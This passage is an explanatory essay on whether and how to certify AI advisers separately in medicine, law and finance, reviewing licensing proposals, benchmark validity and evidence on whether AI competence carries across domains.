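# Certifying AI advisers domain by domain

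## What it means to certify an adviser

Most countries let people practise medicine or law only after they have passed an examination, and they examine each profession separately. AI systems now give anyone who asks answers to many of the questions people take to doctors and lawyers. Certifying an AI adviser would mean testing its competence and vouching for the result. People disagree about whether to certify advisers separately in each domain. A domain is a field of advice, such as medicine, law or personal finance, with its own body of knowledge and usually its own profession.

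Suppose a homeowner has fallen behind on her mortgage, and her lender has sent a notice of foreclosure, the process that lets it sell the house to recover the loan. In the same week, her doctor prescribes a new tablet for high blood pressure, and she gets a tax bill for the retirement savings she withdrew last year to keep up the payments. She asks one chatbot what to do about all three problems.

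To get this help from people she would need a lawyer, a pharmacist and a tax accountant, who qualified by different examinations and would mostly decline each other's questions. Yet her problems run into one another. Drawing more from the retirement account might stop the foreclosure but would add to next year's tax, and if the lender forgives part of the debt, the forgiven sum may itself count as income. Real users bring similar tangles. One provider of legal AI tools, in an interview for the Legal Services Board's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), described people who arrive with legal, financial, housing and personal problems mixed together and may not see that any of them is legal. (The Board oversees the regulation of legal services in England and Wales.)

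### Information and advice

The chatbot might tell the homeowner that some US states make a lender go to court before it can sell a house and others do not. This is information, because its truth does not depend on who asks. If the chatbot reads the notice she has pasted in, works out her deadline and recommends that she file a particular reply, it has applied the law to her facts and proposed a course of action. The Legal Services Board's review classes that as advice, and places a range of tools between information and advice, such as those that assemble documents or help people decide whether they need a lawyer.

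In medicine, too, "Ibuprofen can interfere with some blood-pressure drugs" is information, while "You can go on taking it for your back" is advice. Whether that advice is good depends on the drug, the dose and the state of the patient's kidneys, none of which she has mentioned. Advisory competence is therefore the ability to give a particular person advice that is correct, safe and complete enough to act on. It includes asking for missing facts and sending the person to someone else when necessary.

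In a chat, a general question becomes a request for advice as soon as the user adds her own dates and sums, and this is easy to miss. Several providers told the Legal Services Board's researchers that they present their products as "explainers", partly to avoid the rules on legal advice. Interviewees on all sides accepted that users treat a personalised reply as advice whatever its label. An industry association proposed asking instead whether a tool gives tailored output that a consumer relies on to make a decision. That seems a better test than the provider's label, though it makes the status of an answer depend partly on what the user does next, which the provider may never learn.

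Survey answers show the same ambiguity about what counts as advice. In February 2026, 20% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots to get medical advice. In June the centre asked about specific health uses, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 25% use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the dates and the lists of answers differ. Still, help with working out the cause of one's own symptoms is advice on almost any definition, and some of the people who get it from chatbots may not call it that.

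The homeowner is badly placed to judge the advice. If she knew enough foreclosure law to spot a missed defence, she would hardly need to ask. Even if she loses the house, she may not be able to tell whether better advice would have saved it. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, because the buyer has to take its quality on trust even after using it. According to FindLaw's legal reference pages, a provider's interests can also diverge from the client's, no market remedy for this is perfect, and governments often turn to licensing as further protection.

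All of this applies to human advisers too. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, collects real conversations between chatbots and people with legal disputes. Some of these people already had lawyers and asked the chatbot whether those lawyers had behaved reasonably. One was unimpressed that a solicitor had checked the height of a building on Google Maps.

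User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of good advice. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of Americans who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% call it somewhat helpful and only 5% rate it lower. Those figures would be much the same if a modest share of the answers were wrong in ways that patients could not detect. Checking other sources gives people some protection. In the JUSTICE survey, only 6% of those who took a legal problem to a chatbot used nothing else, and chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else. But cross-checking protects best when one of the sources is an expert, and chatbot users were less likely than the others to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

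### Registration, certification and licensure

Somebody better informed than the client usually checks human advisers. These arrangements vary in strength, and according to *Regulating Health Professionals*, the differences that matter most in practice are where the practitioner's legitimacy comes from, how rigorous the screening at entry is, and how the authorities secure compliance.

Registration is the weakest form of occupational regulation. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US states, gives the example of building contractors who must tell the state their name, address and services before they start work, but need not prove their competence. Certification requires proof of competence but is voluntary. The American Association of Medical Assistants, a private body, awards the title Certified Medical Assistant, and people without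 the title may still do the job. Licensure reserves both the title and the work for licence holders, so a person without a medical licence may not practise as a physician, however skilled.

A credential's everyday name is a poor guide to which of these forms it takes. The National Governors Association points out that a "certified nurse aide" in a US nursing home actually holds a licence, because nobody may do the work without it. The forms can also be combined. A physician usually has a state licence to practise medicine and a certificate from a specialty board that employers value. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) offers a comparable pair from aviation, the pilot's certificate and the separate type rating for particular aircraft, as a model for narrower credentials.

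"Certifying AI" could mean any of the three. Under registration, a company would tell an authority that its chatbot answers questions about foreclosure, and the homeowner would learn only that the chatbot exists and who is behind it. Under certification in the strict sense, an examining body would test systems and let those that passed display a mark, but untested systems could still answer. Under licensure, a system without a licence could not lawfully advise her, and its maker would have to block such answers or face a penalty. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra had licensure in mind for medicine in a 2025 article that asked whether it was time to license artificial intelligence, according to Penn LDI (the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute).

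It is not obvious how strong the regulation of AI advisers should be. Nebraska's guidance, which the National Governors Association quotes, favours licensure when four conditions hold: the potential harm to the public is large enough, practitioners work too independently for close supervision, their scope of practice is easy to distinguish from that of other regulated professions, and most of what they do is not something ordinary people do anyway. A chatbot that gives unsupervised advice on foreclosure meets the conditions on harm and independence fairly easily. The condition on scope is harder to meet, because the same chatbot also discusses medication and taxes. The last condition is also harder, because much of what the chatbot does, such as explaining a letter in plain words, is what a well-read friend might do.

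"Certify" also has two separate uses. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, discuss certifying the people who audit AI systems. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* discusses the human professional who signs off work that an AI produced, and raises the awkward question of what that person's credential then means. Either kind of certification might help the homeowner indirectly, but neither would show her whether the chatbot she is using is competent. No professional checks its answer before she reads it.

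### The model and the deployed system

A certificate also has to specify what it certifies. Most chatbots run on a general-purpose model, which its developer trained for no single task and which will answer questions in every domain. The homeowner uses a deployed system, which is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, safeguards and setting of use. One company may put a model behind a general chatbot, another may instruct the same model to discuss only tenancy law and to draw on a library of statutes, and a hospital may use it to draft replies that a nurse checks. These three systems could give the homeowner quite different answers to the same question.

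Pasfield (2024), in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, argues for this reason that certifiers should test what the user actually encounters. In an analogy he admits is crude, he compares regulating the underlying model to inspecting a drug's ingredients but never the drug itself. The analogy supports testing the finished system, but tests of the model still have some value. If the model's knowledge of foreclosure law is poor, most systems built on it will start with that weakness. But a test of the model can't show whether a particular company's instructions, sources and safeguards have repaired the weakness or made it worse.

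British financial regulation already draws a similar line. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while a tool that a firm sets up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. Because the product's purpose matters, two systems could run on the same model and only one be regulated. In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or would consider buying some. It found that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong.

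### Benchmarks, pass marks and validity

Researchers usually measure AI systems with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred marked questions about foreclosure. They use benchmarks mainly to compare systems, for example when one scores 91% and another 84%. Certification also requires a decision, so it needs a pass mark, the score at or above which the examiner certifies the candidate.

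Setting a pass mark requires a judgement about how much error is tolerable, which statistics alone cannot supply. Under a licensing proposal that Bergman explained in an interview with Penn LDI, a medical AI would have to reach at least the median score of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. This is stricter than the rule for people, since most candidates who score below the median still pass. In law, people don't even agree on what to measure. One company told the Legal Services Board's researchers that the accuracy of advice is hard to measure, and asked how regulators hold human professionals to a standard of accuracy.

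A high score justifies a certificate only to the extent that the test is valid. Validity has several aspects, which a driving test illustrates.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park would have little content validity, however carefully it was marked, because the learner would never meet other traffic. A legal benchmark made up of multiple-choice questions may have a similar gap, because it doesn't require the adviser to read a badly photographed notice or ask when it arrived.

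Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores match or predict an outcome outside the test. For drivers, the natural outcome is crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 of the drivers who passed with almost no faults crash within a year, against 6 in 100 of those who only just passed. The score would then help predict safety on the road. If both groups crashed equally often, it would not, at least among people who passed. Learners who failed are not out driving alone, so nobody can observe how often they would have crashed. The licensing authority therefore lacks the comparison it would most like to see, between people who just passed and people who just failed. Researchers could in principle make this comparison for AI advisers, since systems that might fail a test are already giving advice. The difficulty is finding out what happened to the homeowner and whether the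 advice had anything to do with it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, rather than something that tends to accompany it. A learner driver who has memorised the few routes her local examiners use may pass more from memory than from driving ability, even if those routes test the right content by including every kind of junction. Similarly, an AI model may pass a test because its training data included the questions. Pasfield proposes keeping the certification questions hidden and continually renewing them, which deals with this problem. A subtler problem remains, because examination questions usually supply every fact the candidate needs. A model could be excellent at such questions and much worse at advising a frightened person who leaves half the facts out. Specialists in testing often treat content and criterion validity as evidence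 for construct validity, since a test that samples the right tasks and predicts the right outcomes is probably measuring the right thing.

### AI advice in late 2026

AI advice is already common, though the surveys use different denominators, which makes their figures hard to compare across domains. More than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health each day, according to OpenAI figures reported by Dodds in *The Independent*. In the United States, 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of the eight health purposes in Pew's June survey. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that 18% of the US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year used AI tools. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so this is 13% or 14% of all adults. Only 3% of US adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. In Britain, JUSTICE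 surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 with a recent legal dispute, 233 (16.3%) had taken it to a chatbot. The study did not assess the quality of the replies.

No public body appears to certify AI systems for advisory competence across medicine, law and finance, but the evidence is patchy. In 2024, Pasfield found no standard process for showing that an AI system matches certified human experts in a domain. In a more thorough search covering law, the Legal Services Board's reviewers examined 234 documents from 70 organisations in eight jurisdictions. Only five of the documents were assurance schemes of any kind, and the Legal Services Board (2026) concluded that standards designed for consumer-facing AI legal tools are almost entirely absent. No equally broad search covers medicine or finance.

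The gap may exist partly because certification develops late. The CDEI, a British government unit, interviewed experts from fields such as aerospace and medical devices for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). It reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. Some legislatures have banned AI therapy chatbots instead of waiting for certification. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

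Elsewhere, developers hold much of the practical control. The Legal Services Board's review describes the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as proxy standards that each company can change at will and that offer consumers no meaningful redress. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) similarly argues that decisions inside AI companies are now shifting the boundary of unlicensed legal practice, which courts and bar authorities used to set.

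## The case for separate certification and the schemes proposed

Professional law already sorts human advisers by domain, and most people who want to certify AI advisers would sort them the same way. Few of them spell out why. The argument needs four premises:

1. Competence in one domain does not guarantee competence in another.
2. Tests given in advance can measure competence to advise in a domain.
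3. An authority can attach a certificate to something definite and keep that thing within its domain.
4. The protection is worth its cost, compared with the alternatives.

If competence carried over from one domain to another, the homeowner could trust her chatbot on foreclosure once it had passed an examination in medicine. If tests given in advance measured little, its certificate would mislead her. If nobody could tie the certificate to a particular system, or confine that system to its domain, she would not know whether the certificate covered the answer on her screen. Even a perfectly informative certificate might do more harm than good, for instance if the fees drove free tools off the market.

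The argument needs all four premises, though each is a matter of degree. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. The following sections test the premises against the evidence, but this one first describes the proposed schemes, because they depend on the premises to very different extents.

### Licensing a medical AI like a clinician

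In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) argue that medical device law is a poor fit for general-purpose AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it serves a medical purpose by itself, and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools on that basis, mostly for narrow tasks. Dattani (2025) summarises their reasons in *From Software to Practitioner*. Device review assumes that the software stays fixed, has a narrow label and comes from one manufacturer. A general-purpose model changes often, and it may interpret a scan, dose a drug and counsel a patient. One company's model may also be combined with another company's plug-ins, so that nobody is clearly accountable for the result.

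Licensing already copes with people who have broad skills and go on learning. Bressman and colleagues take physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who treat patients under supervision, as the closest human precedent. Suppose a developer wants hospitals to use its model to read chest scans and adjust doses of blood-pressure drugs. Under their scheme, which Penn LDI sets out in a table, it would go through these steps:

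- The developer applies for a licence for the base model, and the model takes "AI national board examinations" in each competence it is meant to have.
- The model serves a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health system.
- The licensing authority defines its scope of practice, meaning the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Reading adults' scans might need a radiologist's confirmation, for example.
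- Each hospital's AI committee decides which of the licensed functions the model may perform there, much as hospitals now decide which operations a surgeon may carry out. The committee can switch the model off if its results fall below a threshold.
- Every year the model repeats an updated set of tests, and the board reviews its clinical results.
- A disciplinary board hears complaints. It can put a model on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public database of the models it has disciplined.

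Liability would depend on the model's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for restricted or high-risk uses, and the developer would be liable for lower-risk work that the model handled largely by itself.

The yearly retest seems too slow for the problem that motivates the scheme. If models change often, a model updated in February could stay in use until the following January on the previous version's test results. Retesting after every substantial update would fix this, but someone would have to decide which updates count as substantial, a question device regulators also face today.

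Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal, call the proposal a clever thought experiment and are broadly sympathetic to it. They accept that existing rules can handle single-purpose tools. They also think that generative models make mistakes rather like human ones, from missing knowledge or lapses of judgement, which is part of the appeal of comparing them with clinicians. But they note that somebody would still have to assess a model's particular potential for harm before anyone used it, so some central regulation would probably remain. They call responsibility for errors a "thorny question", and they think it is unclear whether anyone could assemble a board with the expertise to judge models as medical boards judge doctors.

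Machine error also differs from human error in how widely it can spread, which matters for licensing. A doctor who misunderstands one drug interaction harms some of her own patients, and colleagues who trained elsewhere may catch the mistake. A model with the same gap can repeat it in every hospital that uses it. A licensing board can tolerate a few weak doctors because each treats a small share of the public, but that reason does not apply to a weak model with a large market share. This supports setting a higher pass mark for models than for people, as the next proposal does.

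Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in JAMA in April 2026. Their framework follows the same pattern but is more ambitious, because it is meant for systems that would handle a defined part of care with little or no human supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI that only helps existing clinicians cannot close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians still limits how much work can be done.

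His example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI would first have to reach the human median on the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialty examinations, though it is disputed whether such scores mean the same for a machine as for a person. It would then see a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did adequately, it would get a one- or two-year licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician, and it would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would set the standard and collect fees from developers.

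Bergman endorses Bressman's approach but would license something slightly different. Bressman would license the base model and have hospitals add their own permissions. Bergman would license a system for a particular setting, because he thinks clinical risk arises where people deploy a model. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool for spotting a dangerous reaction to infection, as evidence that a vendor's good figures may not hold for another hospital's patients. That is a good reason to test locally, but his own example is a clinic with no doctors, where nobody could review the AI's cases. Either clinicians elsewhere would have to review them remotely, or the AI would serve its residency in a better-staffed clinic, whose patients may differ in the ways that worry him.

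Supervision may also lose its value as the systems improve. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Emanuel expects AI eventually to outperform clinicians at gathering information, diagnosing and recommending treatment, and thinks human review could then make the results worse. If so, a supervised period would still produce evidence if reviewers recorded their disagreements with the AI and someone checked who was right. It would be a poor safeguard if reviewers simply overruled the AI.

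Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) address the same problem in *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems*, published in *The Lancet*. They consider systems that work across many medical tasks, for which a certificate in one task would be too narrow.

### Two bills

The Healthy Technology Act (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 238*, 2025) would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill requires no examination or supervised period. It also doesn't specify which drugs the AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions, according to the Office of Rep. David Schweikert's *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025). At the federal level, the bill would therefore leave the assessment of competence to the FDA's existing procedures,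 which Bressman and colleagues consider unsuited to general-purpose models. Utah already allows AI to prescribe some drugs under its own law, so at least one state might meet the bill's requirement for state authorisation.

The bill has not moved past committee. Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, a tracking page last updated in April 2026, lists no cosponsors and no later action, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, an undated overview, also places it in committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so this one will expire in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

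The Cicero Institute, a think tank, offers a far more detailed text in *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), through which state legislators circulate such bills, has posted essentially the same text as a draft for its members to debate. ALEC's version, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, is not yet its official policy. The institute does not name its funders in the bill or in its summary of it. Readers might reasonably want to know who they are, since the drafters promise investors "the certainty they need to deploy capital".

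Under the bill, a state would license a company to provide a clinical service by AI. Each licence would have a class, which records the service's legal basis, and a level from L0 to L3, which records how independently the AI acts. Class A covers services that operate under the state's authority over medical practice and do not rely on FDA clearance. Class B covers software that the FDA has already cleared or approved as a device, and Class C covers therapy, coaching or monitoring that involves no diagnosis.

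Whether a company needs a licence depends on how independently its system acts and how dangerous the patient's condition is. High blood pressure is a chronic condition, so a chatbot that advised the homeowner about ibuprofen and her new tablets would be exempt. A system that changed her dose while a clinician kept the power to intervene would need level L2, and one that prescribed on its own would need L3. If she described crushing chest pain, which is critical, a system that just gave advice would need L1 only if people could reasonably rely on it in place of independent clinical judgement. Most of what patients now ask chatbots would probably fall outside the licence, although the institute promotes the bill as an answer to unregulated consumer apps.

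A new licence is provisional for at least two years, unless the company shows earlier that it meets the benchmarks. During that time the state may confine the service to certain counties, cap the number of patients or require physicians to confirm its decisions. To get a full licence, the company must show that its service performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. That phrase resembles the test courts use for negligence. It is probably a lower standard than Bergman's median, because a doctor can be below the median without being careless.

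Other provisions make it easier for companies to enter the market. The state official in charge must decide within 90 days of a complete application, or 120 if the research needs ethical review. If the official misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once it swears that it has met the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. That licence lasts for up to 90 days, during which the company could treat patients before anyone had checked its evidence.

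The rules would also be hard to tighten later. Any general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI services may do needs a two-thirds vote of a nine-member advisory board, so any four members can block it. Four members are licensed health professionals, one represents the public, and the other four have expertise in fields such as health technology, AI, ethics or patient safety. The drafters want to stop doctors from protecting their own incomes, which is a reasonable fear about licensing boards, but the same rule makes it hard to respond to a real safety problem while the evidence is still thin.

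### Certifying legal assistants

The legal proposals focus on people who have no adviser. In *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants*, Bonardi and Branting (2024) propose that regulators let certified AI systems advise people who go to court without a lawyer. These systems would be exempt from the rules on unauthorised practice, which in many places forbid anyone but a lawyer to give legal advice. The exemption would give developers a reason to seek certification, though a weaker one in Britain, where giving legal advice is not in itself reserved to lawyers.

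They would certify tasks, and list six that matter to such litigants: giving general legal information, drawing out the person's aims and facts, identifying a remedy, assessing whether the facts support a claim to it, predicting the outcome, and drafting the court papers. For each task, a certifying body, preferably independent of the legal regulator, would choose a public benchmark and a pass mark. The system would also need a classifier to work out which task a question calls for. If the homeowner asked for a prediction and the system had passed only for drafting, it would have to tell her that it was not certified to answer.

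Bonardi and Branting derive the pass mark from a simple comparison. Let A be the average benefit of correct advice, B the average harm from incorrect advice, and α the share of advice that is correct. The system does more good than harm if

α × A > (1 − α) × B, which is the same as α > B / (A + B).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system needs to be right more than half the time. If the harm is twice as large, the threshold rises to two-thirds, and if it is nine times as large, to 90%.

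The formula gives a reason for separate certification that does not depend on the first premise. A model that is right 85% of the time in every domain would pass easily where a mistake does about as much harm as a correct answer does good, but fail where a mistake does nine times as much harm. So even if competence carried over perfectly between domains, regulators might want a different pass mark for each domain, and perhaps for each task.

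Some of the formula's assumptions favour the assistant, however. It counts the outcome without the assistant as zero, as if the person would otherwise get no help. Bonardi and Branting are concerned with people who could not afford a lawyer, and for many of them this may be about right. But about a third of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey had also asked a solicitor, so a certified assistant would sometimes compete with better advice. The tasks also build on one another. If the homeowner needed all six, and the system got each right 95% of the time with independent errors, it would get all six right in only about 74% of cases. A system could therefore meet the pass mark for each task and still make at least one error for a fairly large share of people.

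The supply of tests is another problem. Bonardi and Branting match every task to at least one existing dataset, but they concede that many datasets are specific to one jurisdiction or area of law, and that most cover lawyers' tasks. To test how well a system draws out a litigant's aims and facts, they point to part of LawBench, which is based mainly on Chinese law. Someone would have to build a separate foreclosure test for each US state. For document drafting, they suggest scoring how closely the system's wording matches a reference text, but a court paper could match almost perfectly and still give the wrong date.

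Bonardi and Branting also prefer public benchmarks, so that anyone can repeat the tests, while Pasfield wants certifiers to keep their questions hidden. Bonardi and Branting recognize that a model may have seen public questions in training, but they expect technical methods for removing such material from models to solve the problem. Hidden questions seem safer for a certificate. Researchers can't check one another's results if the questions are hidden, but professional examiners already treat secrecy before an exam as normal.

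The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports US state courts, formed a consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells software to lawyers. The consortium's *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) offers courts and legislatures three lighter options, which they could combine.

One option would let companies offer AI legal help if they register each year and disclose that no lawyer provides the service. They would also have to protect users' data, provide a way to report errors and take reasonable measures to test accuracy. NCSC calls the qualifying tools "vetted", but companies would attest to their own compliance, so the scheme is closer to registration than to certification. The regulator could later audit or suspend a company. Companies could not disclaim or limit their liability to users, a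 stronger protection than many consumer products offer.

Another option is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies offer otherwise forbidden services under supervision and report the results. A state could also recognise an independent body to certify providers, much as Bonardi and Branting suggest, although NCSC leaves the standard to that body. Under the remaining option, anyone could give legal advice outside court as long as they did not pose as a lawyer. The state would rely on tort law, consumer law and reputation to deal with bad advice, which assumes that the fourth premise is wrong.

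Colorado has taken a simpler route by publishing a policy of not prosecuting AI tools that focus on improving access to justice, according to Thomson Reuters' *Scaling Justice*. The policy's principles include clear information for consumers and a lawyer in the loop. It removes a legal risk for developers but does not certify their tools.

### How the schemes differ

| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides | On what evidence | For what scope | Who is liable |
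|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The base model, then each hospital's use of it | A licensing board, ideally federal, then hospital committees | Examinations, supervised pilot, yearly retests | Named functions, patients and degree of autonomy | Clinician and institution for restricted or high-risk uses; developer for more autonomous, lower-risk ones |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | A system in a particular clinical setting | A new federal office | Median human examination scores, then supervised cases | A defined set of clinical tasks in that setting | The deploying institution carries "real responsibility" |
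| Cicero Institute | A company's clinical service | A state official, with an advisory board | Performance against human benchmarks in a provisional period | Licence class, level of autonomy and validated uses | The company, with a cap on non-economic damages in the provisional period |
| Bonardi and Branting | Each legal task a system performs | An independent certifier, or the legal regulator | Accuracy on public benchmarks | Certified tasks for people without lawyers | Left open |
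| NCSC, registration option | A provider of legal AI products | The state court, bar or similar body | The provider's attestation that it tests its product | Products marketed for legal help | The provider, which may not disclaim liability |

Most of these five schemes would not cover the homeowner's general chatbot, and none would cover its advice on her tax bill. Bergman's licence is for a system in a clinic, and the Cicero bill exempts advice about her blood pressure. NCSC's registration rule expressly excludes general-purpose models that are not marketed as legal tools. The rule also protects against charges of unauthorised practice, but the chatbot's maker would not get that protection, and its legal position would remain unclear. Bonardi and Branting could cover the chatbot if its maker applied and agreed to block every legal question outside its certified tasks. Bressman's scheme would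 license the underlying model, but only for use in health care.

This may be sensible, because specialised products are easier to define and their makers have more reason to apply. But the tools people already use would remain uncertified, and few people may use the certified ones.

The schemes also put different weight on the second premise. None of the medical schemes relies on an examination alone. Bressman and Bergman both require supervised practice, and the Cicero bill makes performance in the provisional period the main evidence for a full licence. If written tests predicted little about performance with patients, these schemes would lose a filter but keep their main safeguard. Bonardi and Branting's certificate would be weakened much more, because it rests on benchmark scores, with monitoring only after the public has started to use the product.

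Most of the schemes do not certify whole domains either. Bressman proposes certifying functions, such as interpreting images, and Bonardi and Branting propose certifying tasks, such as drafting a reply. They evidently expect a system to be good at one part of medicine or law and poor at another. If competence varies that much within a domain, a single certificate for "medicine" would be too coarse, and the case for certifying domains separately becomes a case for certifying much smaller pieces separately. Each piece then needs its own test, which raises the cost of certification and gives the system more boundaries to observe.

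The schemes are least complete on liability. A certificate could help an injured person by setting a standard that the system failed to meet, or it could help the developer, who could cite the passing score as proof of reasonable care. The Cicero bill favours developers while a licence is provisional, because it caps damages for harms such as pain and distress except in cases of gross negligence or worse, whereas NCSC favours users. Under Bonardi and Branting's scheme, a homeowner who lost her house after following a certified assistant's advice would probably have to go to court to find out whether the certificate protected her or the developer.

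## Whether AI competence differs from one domain to another

The first premise, that competence in one domain does not guarantee competence in another, is clearly true of people. But developers train a general-purpose model on medical textbooks, court judgments and tax guides all at once, so its competence in the three fields might rise and fall together. Psychologists studying human intelligence developed a way to check whether abilities are linked like this.

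### The general factor

AI models' test scores can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each test. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, the tests provide much of the same information. Factor analysis measures this overlap by looking for a small number of hidden dimensions, called factors, that would account for the correlations between the tests. If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, researchers call it a general factor. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted average of all the test scores that captures as much as possible of those differences.

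In people, this first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in scores on cognitive tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). If it accounted for all of them, psychologists could give each person one test and work out their other results from it. Likewise, if an AI adviser's score in one domain predicted all its other scores, separate examinations in medicine, law and finance would be redundant.

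AI models come closer than people do to having a single general ability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It covered twelve tests and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as how long it reasons before it answers. The main results rest on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order. The first component, which is the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 79.4% of the total, with each test counted equally.

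Four of the tests imitate paid work, such as producing professional documents or resolving bank customers' problems. Zhu checked in two ways whether these "economic" tests measure something distinct. Under the rule fixed before the analysis, they formed no separate factor. Zhu then hid each economic test in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A plain average of the eleven explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a set of three factors explained about 81%, so a single number loses a little information. The three factors' advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

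None of the twelve tests is specifically about medicine or law, so they bear on the premise only indirectly. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*. They used the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects from the MMLU benchmark. Correlations between pairs of subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. They also estimated a general trait for each model and compared the models' ranking on that trait with their ranking in each subject. The rankings agreed almost perfectly in professional accounting (0.995), professional law (0.993) and professional medicine (0.988). College mathematics was the main exception, at 0.442.

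Those figures suggest that a ranking of the models for law would also work for medicine. But about 98% of the models are community variants, which hobbyists and small teams made by adjusting one of a few openly available models. Because these thousands of models are so closely related, they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The median model also has only 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the systems that most people consult are probably far larger.

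The near-perfect rankings are also partly a product of the method, which pulls each subject's estimates towards the general trait. The median of 0.916 comes from raw scores, so it does not have this problem. Even in this sample, performance in law was somewhat separate from general performance. When Xie and colleagues forced all 56 subjects to share one ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places. The models that fell furthest had done particularly well on questions that the shared ranking discounted, many of them in professional law.

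Scores on different tests move together partly because models differ in size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 sets of reasoning puzzles and found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. A conventional analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. When Kearns instead assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, flattening near the floor and the ceiling, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes the dominant factor mainly to size, but the split appeared whether or not the analysis included size, so the assumed curve seems to have produced it. The apparent strength of a general factor therefore depends a good deal on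 the statistician's assumptions.

The models' ages are another reason the correlations are so high. In Zhu's data the general factor closely tracks release date, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 configurations the true drop could be anything from nothing to more than 30 points. Candidates for certification in any one season would be roughly the same age, so much of what raises the correlations in a sample of old and new models would be missing among them.

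The correlations could also weaken if developers began to specialise. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. This is only weak evidence, because the first group had eight models and the second had four.

### Order and level

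All of these studies measure whether the model that ranks first on one test also ranks first on another. A certificate depends on how well a model performs, because even the top-ranked model may be too poor to help a client.

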